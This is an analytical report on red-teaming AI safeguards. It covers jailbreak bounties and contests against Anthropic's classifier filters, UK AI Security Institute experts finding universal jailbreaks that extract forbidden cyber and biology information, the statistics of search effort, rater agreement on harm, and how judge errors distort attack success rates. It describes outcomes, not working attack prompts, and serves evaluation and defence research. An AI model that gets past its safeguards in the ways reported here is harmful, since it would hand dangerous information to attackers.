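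Anthropic introduced cash prizes on the third day of the contest. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic ruled that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. It considered another participant's jailbreak borderline, because the participant had to supply parts of the answer to the last question and make substantial changes for some of the others. The other two got detailed answers to every question, but their methods didn't meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

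An automated grader, built on Claude, compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards and decided whether the two shared enough detail. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those on the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of results, and regraded submissions from the two people who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth.

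The demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants could learn at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in ordinary service it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them and fix weaknesses as they appeared. But the demo lasted only a week, and a determined attacker could keep going for months.

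The open crowd in the demo found a universal jailbreak and the selected group in the bounty did not, but this is almost no evidence about which group was better. Testers spent 3,700 hours on the demo and 3,000 on the bounty. If the two systems were equally hard to break and every hour of testing was equally productive, a single universal jailbreak would turn up in the demo 55% of the time by chance. The questions and the conditions also differed.

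### The continuing bounty

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes further bounties on four versions of the filters. These bounties used eight questions and kept the half-detail rule for passing. The paper also counts *high-risk vulnerabilities*, defined as attacks that passed on at least six of the eight questions.

| Version of the filters | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
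|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One check that reads the reply in context | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| A cheap check, then a fuller one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None with full detail |
| Final version, January 2026 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | None |

The system in the first row is a newer implementation of the design Anthropic tested in 2025. Bounty participants can find universal jailbreaks, given enough attempts. The four finders reported spending an average of 27 hours, and the one universal jailbreak in the second row took 100 hours.

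Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. The only high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. These participants had more help than those in the 2025 bounty, including practice questions with marking schemes. The top reward had risen to $35,000, and Anthropic had shifted money from partial jailbreaks to universal ones. The filters were practical by then, refusing only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

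The falling rate in the table is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, because the last figure depends on a single finding. If the final version had been as weak as the first, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it had been only as strong as the third version, that chance would have been about 48%. The final version is cheaper to run, but the bounties can't show that it is harder to break than the one before it.

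### What 3,000 hours without success can show

Suppose each hour of testing has the same small chance, *r*, of producing a universal jailbreak. The chance of finding none in *T* hours is then about e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. If testers find none in 3,000 hours, the 95% upper confidence limit on *r* is therefore about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. Using the best estimate of 4,720 hours lowers that limit to about one per 1,600.

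Even this is a modest assurance, since five people working full-time could put in 1,000 hours in five weeks. The calculation also assumes that everyone's hours are equally productive, so it can be badly wrong if a few people have most of the skill.

The table below shows three large pools of possible testers. In each pool, testers would find an average of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, but skill is spread differently among them. An organiser picks 183 people at random from the pool, and each works for about 16 hours, for a total of 3,000 hours.

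| Who has the skill | Average time a skilled person needs | Chance that the bounty finds nothing | Chance that one skilled attacker succeeds within 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, equally | 1,000 hours | 5% | 10% |
| 10 people in every 183 | 55 hours | 7% | 84% |
| 1 person in every 183 | 5.5 hours | 39% | Over 99% |

In the last case, the bounty would find nothing 39% of the time, mostly because nobody with the necessary skill happened to take part. A skilled attacker would need less than a working day on average, so an organiser who concluded that a universal jailbreak takes 1,000 hours to find would overestimate the time needed by the only people who could find one.

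When skill is this uneven, it makes more sense to count people than hours. If none of 183 randomly chosen people can break a system, then at 95% confidence up to 1.6% of similar people might still be able to, or about 1,600 in a pool of 100,000. This assumes that anyone capable would have succeeded in the time they spent, which is optimistic, because later universal jailbreaks took 27 hours on average to find against one system and 100 hours against another.

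Anthropic preferred experienced participants rather than choosing at random, so its bounty is better evidence about ordinary attackers than the calculation suggests. It is still poor evidence about the few most skilled people in the world, who may not have applied.

Experience also matters. Someone who has spent 20 hours learning how a filter reacts has a better chance of getting past it in the next hour than someone who has just arrived. In the demo, all four participants who cleared every level did so in the last two of the seven days. If each had been equally likely to finish on any day, the chance of this would have been less than 1%. Learning is one explanation, but the levels also took time to work through, and the prizes may have drawn in stronger competitors.

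A larger crowd can therefore find harder failures, because it is more likely to include a rare expert and has more people who might keep trying. Adding another hundred beginners to a crowd that already has an expert, however, adds little depth.

### What expert teams have found

The UK AI Security Institute has the strongest published record of finding universal jailbreaks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute's experts found them in every system they tested. The jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information that was roughly as accurate as the answers of a similar model without safeguards.

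In tests on biological misuse, an expert took 10 minutes to break one leading system, using a publicly known weakness. Breaking another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice would have needed far longer.

The seven hours are the time one successful search took, while the 3,000 are all participants' time added together, so the two figures are not directly comparable. These measures can differ widely. In the continuing bounty, participants made 695,000 attempts on the first version. If they worked at the pace of those who attacked the final version, about 114 attempts an hour, this took around 6,100 hours. That is about 1,500 hours of participants' combined time per universal jailbreak, although the finders spent an average of 27 hours.

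The systems also differed in how well they resisted attack. UK AISI found that some recent models still fell to widely available basic jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. The same model could be well defended against biology questions and much weaker elsewhere. These differences seemed to depend mostly on how much effort the developer had put into defences, since more capable models weren't noticeably harder to break.

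A footnote by Cunningham and colleagues comes closest to comparing a bounty with experts on the same system. In 569,000 attempts on the third version of the filters, no bounty participant found a jailbreak that got answers to every question as detailed as an unprotected model's. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, after substantial effort and with automated tools.

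This is evidence that a bounty can miss a failure that experts can find. But the footnote doesn't give the experts' hours or compare their access with the participants', so their success may have come as much from time, tools or information as from skill. The paper reports no such success against the final version.

### Results from 2026

Experts have continued to succeed quickly in more recent tests, which have also covered cyberattacks. In May 2026, The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute's team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. In another test, on an unnamed chatbot, the experts used a program to send thousands of prompts, so an hour of an expert's time can include far more attempts than a person could type.

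OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a later search in more detail. The institute attacked the model's safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI made repairs after each. In every round before the July launch, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact.

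A jailbreak can get past the filters but make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on an earlier Claude model, which had scored 74% on difficult science questions. Its score fell to 32% under one attack and 49% under the other. The depth of a finding therefore depends on how well the jailbroken model works, as well as on how many forbidden questions it answers.

As in its 2025 tests, the institute could see OpenAI's internal rules and the AI monitor's reasoning. It also learned immediately how the filters had classified each message. OpenAI gave similar feedback to four private red-teaming organisations, which tested the model over more than a month. Many of them had worked on earlier launches.

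OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. The best one initially let an attacker complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards, and OpenAI's fixes reduced this to zero. OpenAI says it also worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported. But the institute expected more testing to find similar ones, so fixing known jailbreaks didn't show that the system was safe from new attacks.

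Since then, OpenAI has strengthened the model's own refusals. OpenAI reports that its later model Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates don't measure how long an expert would need to find a new jailbreak.

Anthropic's recent results look better for the defenders. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, published in June, describes breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", based on internal testing, an outside bounty and the UK institute's work. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after the launch, and that Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak.

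In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reported no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical" severity. This does not rule out less serious jailbreaks, and it is hard to compare with the institute's findings on GPT-5.6 because those concerned universal jailbreaks.

### A fair comparison

These figures show that small expert teams can find universal jailbreaks repeatedly, and that bounties sometimes find them too. They can't be used to rank crowds against experts, because the testers attacked different systems, with different questions, rules for success and amounts of feedback.

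To compare how well a crowd and an expert team find the hardest failures, researchers could freeze a set of protected systems and have each group attack every system separately. Both groups would need the same forbidden questions, automated tools and feedback. Judges who didn't know which group had obtained an answer would grade it by a rule fixed in advance.

The researchers would also have to decide whether to give the groups equal time or equal money. The demo's $55,000 in prizes came to about $15 per hour of testing. At the $100 an hour that OpenAI reportedly paid its GPT-4 experts, the same sum would buy 550 hours instead of 3,700. It would be worth running both comparisons, because a crowd might find less than experts in the same number of hours but more for the same money.

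Privileged access is one reason to use a managed team, but it would confound a test of skill. The researchers could give half of each group ordinary access and the other half the filters' internal scores. If the experts did better only when they had the scores, a company might improve its bounty by sharing more information with participants.

The main result would be the time each group took to find its first universal jailbreak. The researchers would have to include failed searches, recorded for example as "not found within 500 hours", because dropping them would make a group that rarely succeeded look fast. They should also record the largest number of questions that any one jailbreak got the model to answer, since a search can come close without succeeding.

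If experts could break 70% of systems within the time limit and a crowd could break 30%, the researchers would need to test about two dozen systems to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 3,000 hours per system, the crowd testing would take about 72,000 hours.

A cheaper design would have many people work alone on a few systems and log their hours. The researchers could then draw thousands of simulated crowds and teams from the records and see how quickly each would have succeeded. This would show how much depth the hundredth participant adds, and how much depends on the best three. It would not measure what people gain by working together, which may be important, since a pair found the demo's universal jailbreak.

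## How far testers agree on what is harmful

Anthropic could grade answers about chemical weapons against a list of facts that a useful answer would contain. Nobody can write such a list to decide whether a joke about a religion is harmful, so the verdict may depend on who is judging. A crowd and a hired team could read the same conversations and report different numbers of failures, even if they were equally good at attacking the model.

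### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Two members of the museum's staff, Ana and Ben, judged the same hundred conversations and agreed on seventy. Suppose they gave these verdicts:

| | Ben: failure | Ben: no failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: failure | 25 | 20 | 45 |
| Ana: no failure | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

Ana called 45% of the conversations failures and Ben called 35%. If they had given verdicts at random at those rates, both would have said "failure" for 0.45 × 0.35 = 15.75% of conversations, and both would have said "no failure" for 0.55 × 0.65 = 35.75%. They would therefore have agreed on 51.5% by luck. *Cohen's kappa* is the share of the remaining 48.5% on which they managed to agree:

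(0.70 − 0.515) / (1 − 0.515) = 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than luck would produce, and a negative value means less.

The same 70% agreement would be much less impressive if failures were rare. Suppose Ana and Ben each marked 20 of the 100 conversations as failures, and five of these were the same. They would still agree on 70 conversations, but they would be expected to agree on 68 by chance, so kappa would be 0.06.

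A high percentage of agreement can be misleading in real tests too. *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests how safely language models act as counsellors, had a language model and two human experts judge the same replies. The model's verdicts matched the experts' in 78% to 87% of cases, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Those figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement in roughly 64% to 80% of cases.

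*Fleiss's kappa* extends the idea to more than two raters by counting the pairs who agree. If three of four raters call a reply harmful, three of the six pairs agree. The statistic averages this share over all the replies and then corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It doesn't take the order of points on a scale into account, so a 3 and a 4 count as the same disagreement as a 0 and a 4.

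*Krippendorff's alpha* is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be calculated when some ratings are missing, and researchers can choose a version that treats ratings that are close together as smaller disagreements. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) follows the convention that an alpha of at least 0.80 is good and one below 0.67 is too low to support conclusions.

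### Agreement in two red-teaming studies

In Anthropic's 2022 study of crowdworkers (Ganguli et al.), three reviewers re-rated each of 1,000 attacks on the same five-point scale of success that the attacker had used. Fleiss's kappa among the four raters was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the scale was reduced to yes or no, and to 0.55 when the attacker's own rating was also left out.

Agreement was likely to rise somewhat when the researchers dropped the five-point scale, because small differences between ratings no longer counted as disagreements. The attackers' ratings may have differed from the reviewers' because the attackers knew what they had been trying to achieve. Anthropic had also deliberately left "harmful" undefined, so everyone could interpret it differently. But the reviewers could discuss examples in a shared chat channel, and they might have agreed even less if they had worked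 alone.

Giving raters a written policy didn't clearly improve agreement. Raters in Google DeepMind's STAR study judged whether the model had broken a specific rule, and some had medical or fact-checking expertise. Weidinger and colleagues report an alpha of 0.50 on a four-point scale and 0.47 for yes-or-no judgments. The comparison is rough because the two studies covered different models and harms and used different statistics.

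The researchers also described similar agreement scores differently. Ganguli and colleagues called the agreement in their study "poor to fair", while Weidinger and colleagues called the agreement in STAR "reasonable", although it was too low to rely on by Krippendorff's convention.

### Differences between groups of raters

Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether people judge attacks on their own demographic group differently. In the paper's table, in-group raters said the model had broken the rules on hate speech or stereotypes in 45% of cases, compared with 39% for out-group raters. The text gives the out-group figure as 30%. Neither out-group figure fits the table's breakdown by rule. Out-group raters flagged 41% of cases under each rule, so the combined figure should be about 41%.

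In-group and out-group raters differed clearly only on hate speech, which in-group raters flagged in 50% of cases and out-group raters in 41%. For stereotypes, the gap of 44% to 41% could easily be due to chance. Only 17% of the dialogues had raters of both kinds, so some of the gap may come from differences between the dialogues.

The written explanations suggest that the groups noticed different things. In-group raters more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Out-group raters seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive statement. They also seemed more likely to excuse a reply that included a disclaimer.

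*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation that divided raters. A person suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and a chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when they returned. Of 104 American raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and eight were unsure. Two raters picked at random would have given the same verdict only 46% of the time.

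Only 36% of the 25 White raters called the conversation unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. By age, the share was 55% among Generation Z and 67% among Generation X and older raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of violence against Black Americans explains the racial difference. But they chose this conversation to illustrate their argument, so most conversations probably divide people less sharply.

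Larger studies of images have found much smaller average differences between groups. For *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues asked 630 people, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, to rate about 1,000 AI-generated images from the public Adversarial Nibbler challenge. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating of personal harm was 1.20 among Black raters and 0.77 among White raters. But if one person from each group rated an image, the Black rater would give the higher score only about 57% of the time.

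Raters in some smaller groups agreed with each other more than raters in broader groups did. Generation Z raters as a whole agreed with each other only slightly more than with outsiders, while young Black raters had a distinctly shared view. A team that recruited one young person and one Black person might therefore still miss that view.

The researchers also compared these raters with experts trained in safety policy, five per image. For about 25% of the images, the diverse raters judged the image unsafe but a majority of the experts called it safe. The gap was widest for images involving bias. The experts were sometimes stricter about violence.

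That 25% would probably be lower for an ordinary set of images, because the researchers favoured images that had divided the experts. Either all five experts or none had called the image unsafe in 78% of cases in the full collection, but in only 42% of cases in the study's sample. This selection also helps explain why agreement among the diverse raters was only 0.25.

Differences between groups also depend on whether raters are asked about harm to themselves or to others. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, analysed ratings and comments from 637 people on images from the same challenge. When asked how harmful an image was to themselves, Black raters scored it 0.39 points higher on average than White raters. When asked how harmful other people would find it, the gap fell to 0.19. An organiser who asks only about other people could conclude that the groups mostly agree.

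An organiser can only weakly predict people's verdicts from their demographics. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans each rated how harmful the same 150 requests to an AI were. The researchers deliberately included many borderline cases. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or about 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits. Features of the requests explained about 27%. Raters disagreed most about requests designed to be moderately to highly harmful.

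Recruiting a varied team is still worthwhile, because a small average difference can matter a lot for particular content, as with the lynching conversation. But two people of the same age, gender and ethnicity may well disagree, so one person can't represent a whole group.

### Why raters disagree

Some disagreements come from unclear instructions. STAR's raters differed over whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rules, and over whether to blame the model when an attacker had tricked it. In the image study, Wang and colleagues told raters to concentrate on the image, but many also judged the prompt that had produced it. The instructions said nothing about image quality, and one rater took a distorted face as a sign of pain. Clearer instructions might not prevent this. Wang and colleagues doubt that organisers can reasonably expect raters to separate an image's safety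 from its quality.

People can also understand a case equally well and still disagree because of their values or experience. Jafari and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI answers to questions about mental health. The psychiatrists used the same detailed scoring guide and had practised together for 90 minutes. Yet only about 27% of the variation in their scores reflected differences between the answers. The rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from measurement error.

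The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether the AI had made its limits clear. One gave 92% of the answers a 2 out of 5 because the AI didn't explicitly say it wasn't a professional. Another thought it was enough for the AI to suggest professional help. Of the 170 answers that the more lenient psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave 163 a 2. Alpha, which measures agreement, was −0.20 for this quality, so the psychiatrists agreed less than they would have by chance.

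Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement wouldn't resolve such differences. That seems right about the psychiatrists' opinions, but a scoring guide that specified whether the reminder was compulsory might have brought their scores closer. They could have applied the same rule even if they disagreed about whether it was a good one.

Lack of subject knowledge is harder to spot because it doesn't always cause disagreement. Ganguli and colleagues doubted whether their crowdworkers could judge instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine. If only one of two reviewers recognised that a recipe wouldn't work, they might disagree about whether it was dangerous. But if neither knew any chemistry, both might call it dangerous, and their agreement would make them look reliable.

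Finally, some raters are careless. To find them, Homan and colleagues looked for people who gave the same answer over and over, worked unusually fast or slowly, or disagreed with others unusually often. They then checked those people's answers by hand and removed 31 of them from the data. The manual check mattered because someone who often disagrees may be careless or may be the only person who understands an insult.

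### Inconsistent raters and reworded requests

Raters can also contradict themselves, so a difference between raters may not reflect a difference in values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched the PluriHarms data for similar requests and judged three pairs to have the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request about disabling a nuclear reactor's protections and 0 to a reworded version.

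This is limited evidence about the effect of wording. There were only three pairs, and the requests in each pair didn't mean exactly the same thing, so raters may have noticed real differences. PluriHarms also didn't ask anyone to rate an identical request twice, and some scores would probably have changed even if the wording had stayed the same. In another dataset, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

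Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no settled opinion and make one up when asked. Even raters who passed attention checks were inconsistent, so carelessness doesn't fully explain the problem. Less consistent raters also tended to give lower harm scores, so averaging wouldn't simply cancel out their inconsistency.

### A test for separating the causes

An organiser can test for each cause by changing one thing and seeing whether the disagreement shrinks.

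| Possible cause | What the organiser does | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Adds some obvious cases and repeats some earlier ones | A rater gets the obvious cases wrong or reverses clear verdicts |
| Unclear instructions | Gives a random half of the raters a clearer rule | Disagreement falls more in that half |
| Lack of knowledge | Gives a random half of the raters a specialist's note on the facts | Disagreement falls more in that half |
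| Different values or experience | Asks the remaining raters for reasons and compares groups | Attentive, informed raters keep their verdicts and give coherent reasons |

The raters who get no help also need to judge the cases again, because some disagreements will disappear on a second look. Suppose 30% of the verdicts in the museum's test conflict at first. On the second attempt, the figure falls to 27% among raters given no help and to 12% among those given a clearer rule about hints. The rule then accounts for about 15 points of the 18-point drop, and the other three would probably have happened anyway.

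The organiser should repeat cases on which raters agreed as well as those on which they disagreed. Some agreements happened by chance, so repeating only the disagreements would make the raters appear to converge even if they hadn't.

Asking raters the same question more than once can't detect every misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of one rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Both may answer consistently, so the organiser would need to interview them or compare how different groups respond to the same questions.

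A clearer rule can also hide differences in values. Ben might follow the museum's rule allowing strong hints while thinking that they spoil the hunt. Asking him separately whether a reply breaks the rule and whether he thinks it is harmful would reveal that difference.

### Contested and uncontested risks

How much agreement an organiser should expect depends on the kind of failure. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* distinguishes two kinds of risk. People may dispute the definition or seriousness of *dissentive* risks, such as hate speech, but they agree that *consentive* risks, such as leaks of private information, are unacceptable in any context. Of the 104 research papers in its review, 69 dealt with dissentive risks, 19 with consentive risks, 14 with both and two with neither.

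One argument against focusing on contested harms is that it diverts effort from failures that are never acceptable, and can produce models that refuse harmless requests. The opposite worry is that people may disagree about a risk because it hurts some of them more than others. If researchers worked only on harms that everyone recognised, they would neglect harms that mostly affect a minority.

The paper describes the distinction as a spectrum, and some of its examples seem to fall between the ends. It counts writing material for phishing, which tricks people into revealing passwords, as an uncontested risk, but a company might want fake phishing emails to train its staff. Suicide was among the subjects that most divided Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists, though it may look like one on which experts would agree. The psychiatrists agreed modestly more on answers about attention deficit hyperactivity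 disorder.

The distinction still helps interpret a low kappa. If raters disagree about whether a chatbot revealed a customer's real address, at least one of them is probably wrong, and the organiser should find out who. But raters may disagree about whether a joke was hateful without any of them being wrong.

How far testers agree about a risk also affects who should judge it. One competent specialist, or a program that checks for an address, may be enough for an uncontested risk. If the risk is contested, adding more judges from the same background won't reveal what other groups would object to.

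### Disagreement as error and as information

The case for removing disagreement is partly practical. A developer has to decide whether to fix a problem, and a bounty program has to decide whether to pay. If raters' verdicts change from day to day, the developer can't easily tell whether a new filter has worked. Ghafouri and colleagues add that some ratings don't express an opinion at all, so keeping them would introduce noise without representing anyone. Excluding the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests, which suggests that the problem affects results in practice.

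Other researchers treat disagreement as information about who is harmed. Weidinger and colleagues warn that a majority vote can hide the judgement of the people a reply attacks. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, collected ratings from many demographic groups so that developers can build models that adapt to conflicting views of safety. Averaging can also produce a score that reflects no rater's judgement, as it would if one psychiatrist gave an answer 4 because it suggests professional help, another gave it 2 because it lacks a reminder, and the result was 3.

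Li and colleagues provide some evidence that individual differences are more than noise. They showed a language model 100 of a person's ratings and asked it to predict that person's other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points out of 100 on average, compared with about 25 when it saw everyone's average ratings instead. Random ratings wouldn't have improved its predictions. But part of the improvement may have come from learning that some people use higher numbers than others, which is weak evidence about their values.

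Neither approach works as a general rule, because the cause of disagreement matters more than the amount. Careless verdicts and factual mistakes should be corrected, but an organiser who removes people merely for being in the minority may discard the finding that an open programme was meant to produce.

### Whether agreement in a small team means accuracy

A managed team should find it easier to agree, because its members can train together and ask each other about difficult cases. The best evidence that this can work is *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), in which six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians judging each one. They reached an alpha of 0.77, far above the level in Jafari and colleagues' study.

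| Study | Raters | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | The attacker and three reviewers | Whether an attack succeeded | Kappa 0.49 |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Raters matched by expertise or demographic group | Whether a model broke a rule | Alpha 0.50 |
| Rastogi and colleagues | 630 demographically diverse people | Harm in images, many of which had divided experts | 0.25 |
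| Jafari and colleagues | Three psychiatrists with different approaches | Eight qualities of mental health answers | Alpha 0.15 |
| Bentley and colleagues | Six clinicians with one employer | Safety in conversations about suicide | Alpha 0.77 |

The table can't show that small teams agree more than crowds, because the tasks differ too much and one of the small teams has the lowest score. Comparing the two groups of clinicians is more informative. Bentley and colleagues broke each judgement into specific items, 30 in all, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. They also trained the clinicians and gave them feedback after every 30 conversations. Jafari and colleagues used broader scales and deliberately chose psychiatrists with different approaches.

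The clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study all worked for Spring Health, which developed the scoring guide, so they may already have had similar ideas about good care. The study can't separate the effect of this shared background from that of a precise guide. The clinicians also still had serious disagreements when using the guide. All three agreed in about 75% of judgements, and the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

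A language model using the same guide agreed even more closely with the clinicians' consensus, with an alpha of 0.81. The guide is therefore clear enough for different judges to apply consistently. Showing that chatbots with good scores keep suicidal people safer would require evidence about what happens to users.

Disagreement within a team limits how accurate it can be, since two people who contradict each other can't both be right about a matter of fact. But agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Suppose three retired teachers judge the museum's conversations, all think strong hints are good teaching, and agree with one another on 95 of 100 cases. Three parents who all think strong hints spoil the game also agree with one another on 95. Each team looks reliable, yet the two teams contradict each other about nearly every strong hint.

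The museum can settle some of these cases because it defined a failure as a reply from which a child could read off the answer. Staff could show the disputed hints to children who don't know the answers and count how many can then give them. No similar experiment can settle whether a joke is hateful, but the organiser could give the same rule and conversations to a second team with a different background. If both teams reached the same verdicts, a shared background would be a less likely explanation for their agreement.

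## How disagreement and judging rules change the results

Suppose three raters read the same 100 conversations with the museum's chatbot. All three flag 10 of them as failures, two raters flag another 15, and only one rater flags another 25. The failure rate is 10% if the museum requires all three raters to flag a conversation, 25% if it requires at least two, and 50% if it requires only one.

| Rule | Conversations counted as failures | Failure rate |
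|---|---|---|
| Unanimity: all three raters flag it | 10 | 10% |
| Majority: at least two flag it | 25 | 25% |
| Any flag: at least one flags it | 50 | 50% |

All three rates describe the same verdicts correctly. Requiring unanimity is sensible before paying a large reward, because a mistake costs money. Counting every reply that anyone flags is better for a first search for dangerous replies, when staff will read everything flagged anyway. Majority voting is a common compromise. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), for example, three people checked some of an automated judge's verdicts and settled their disagreements by majority vote.

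The number of raters also matters, because adding a rater can raise the any-flag rate but never lower it, while the reverse is true of the unanimous rate. If twenty people rated each conversation from a crowd and three rated each one from a team, an any-flag rule could make the crowd look better at finding failures even if the conversations were identical.

The choice of voting rule can change which of two systems looks safer. Suppose that on a second chatbot all three raters flag 5 conversations, two flag another 30, and one flags another 5. Its failure rate is 5% under unanimity, 35% under majority, and 40% if any single flag counts. It looks safer than the first chatbot under the unanimity and any-flag rules, but less safe under majority.

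Voting also corrects mistakes if the judges make them independently. If each of three judges wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, a majority will wrongly flag only about 0.7%. But a vote can't correct a mistake that all the judges share. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, found that, for some types of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but contradicted the human labels.

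### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues compare an attack success rate to the survival rate in a medical trial. A trial's survival rate is useful mainly as an estimate of how future patients will do. Similarly, an attack success rate is useful as an estimate of how a system would fare against attacks outside the test. Testers therefore have to settle the goals, conditions and criterion of success first. If these differ between two tests, comparing the rates is like comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

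Attackers try to get models to answer forbidden requests, called goals, but some test sets include goals that are barely forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. Ten were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, but the researchers judged that answering would clearly break the rules for only one. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Another prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers such prompts gets a high failure rate because the test counts helpful answers as failures.

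Test conditions include the system's settings, the attackers' access and the number of tries. In tests on Llama 2, a model from 2023, one study sampled 392 responses to each request with its own method and only one with a rival method. It reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for the rival.

The rule for what counts as a successful attack can matter even more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight kinds of attack on three small open models. One kind, which translated requests into less widely spoken languages, succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when the judge counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. It succeeded in only four (2.7%) when the judge was a language model that also scored how specific and convincing each reply was. The attack ranked first of the eight under the first judge and last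 under the second.

The researchers read 50 of the selected replies from one model and found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English. This is good evidence that the first judge was too lenient, but it doesn't show that the 2.7% figure is right, because Nguyen and colleagues hadn't checked the second judge against independent human labels.

Human labels also depend on the criterion used. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) report that FAR.AI's testers required enough concrete detail for a specialist to check. A willing but vague answer could meet the first criterion but not the second. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts partly successful attacks as successes when a yes-or-no verdict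 is needed, which is also reasonable and would raise the attack success rate.

### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

Even with a clear criterion, judges make mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for their effect when each attack gets one try:

expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The expected rate is the success rate the judge would report on average. α is the true share of attacks that succeed and is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that the judge accepts as successes.

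In one paper's example, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge classifies about 80% of the replies from each correctly. But the judge reports a success rate of 46% for one system and 60% for the other. The error rates below are calculated from those figures.

| | TPR | FPR | Calculation | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 | 0.46 |
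| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 | 0.60 |

System B looks 14 points less safe because the judge is more likely to count attacks on it as successful. This can happen even when the same judge scores both systems and has the same overall accuracy on each. The example is hypothetical, but Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges often mistook a distinctive kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, and rarely made that mistake with other models.

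Judges also differ greatly. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested a purpose-built classifier that caught 97.4% of real successes, and 83.5% of the successes it reported were real. It would therefore report about 117 successes for every 100 real ones. Three general chat models were right about as often when they reported a success, but they caught only 6% to 65% of real successes. The least sensitive would report six or seven successes for every 100 real ones.

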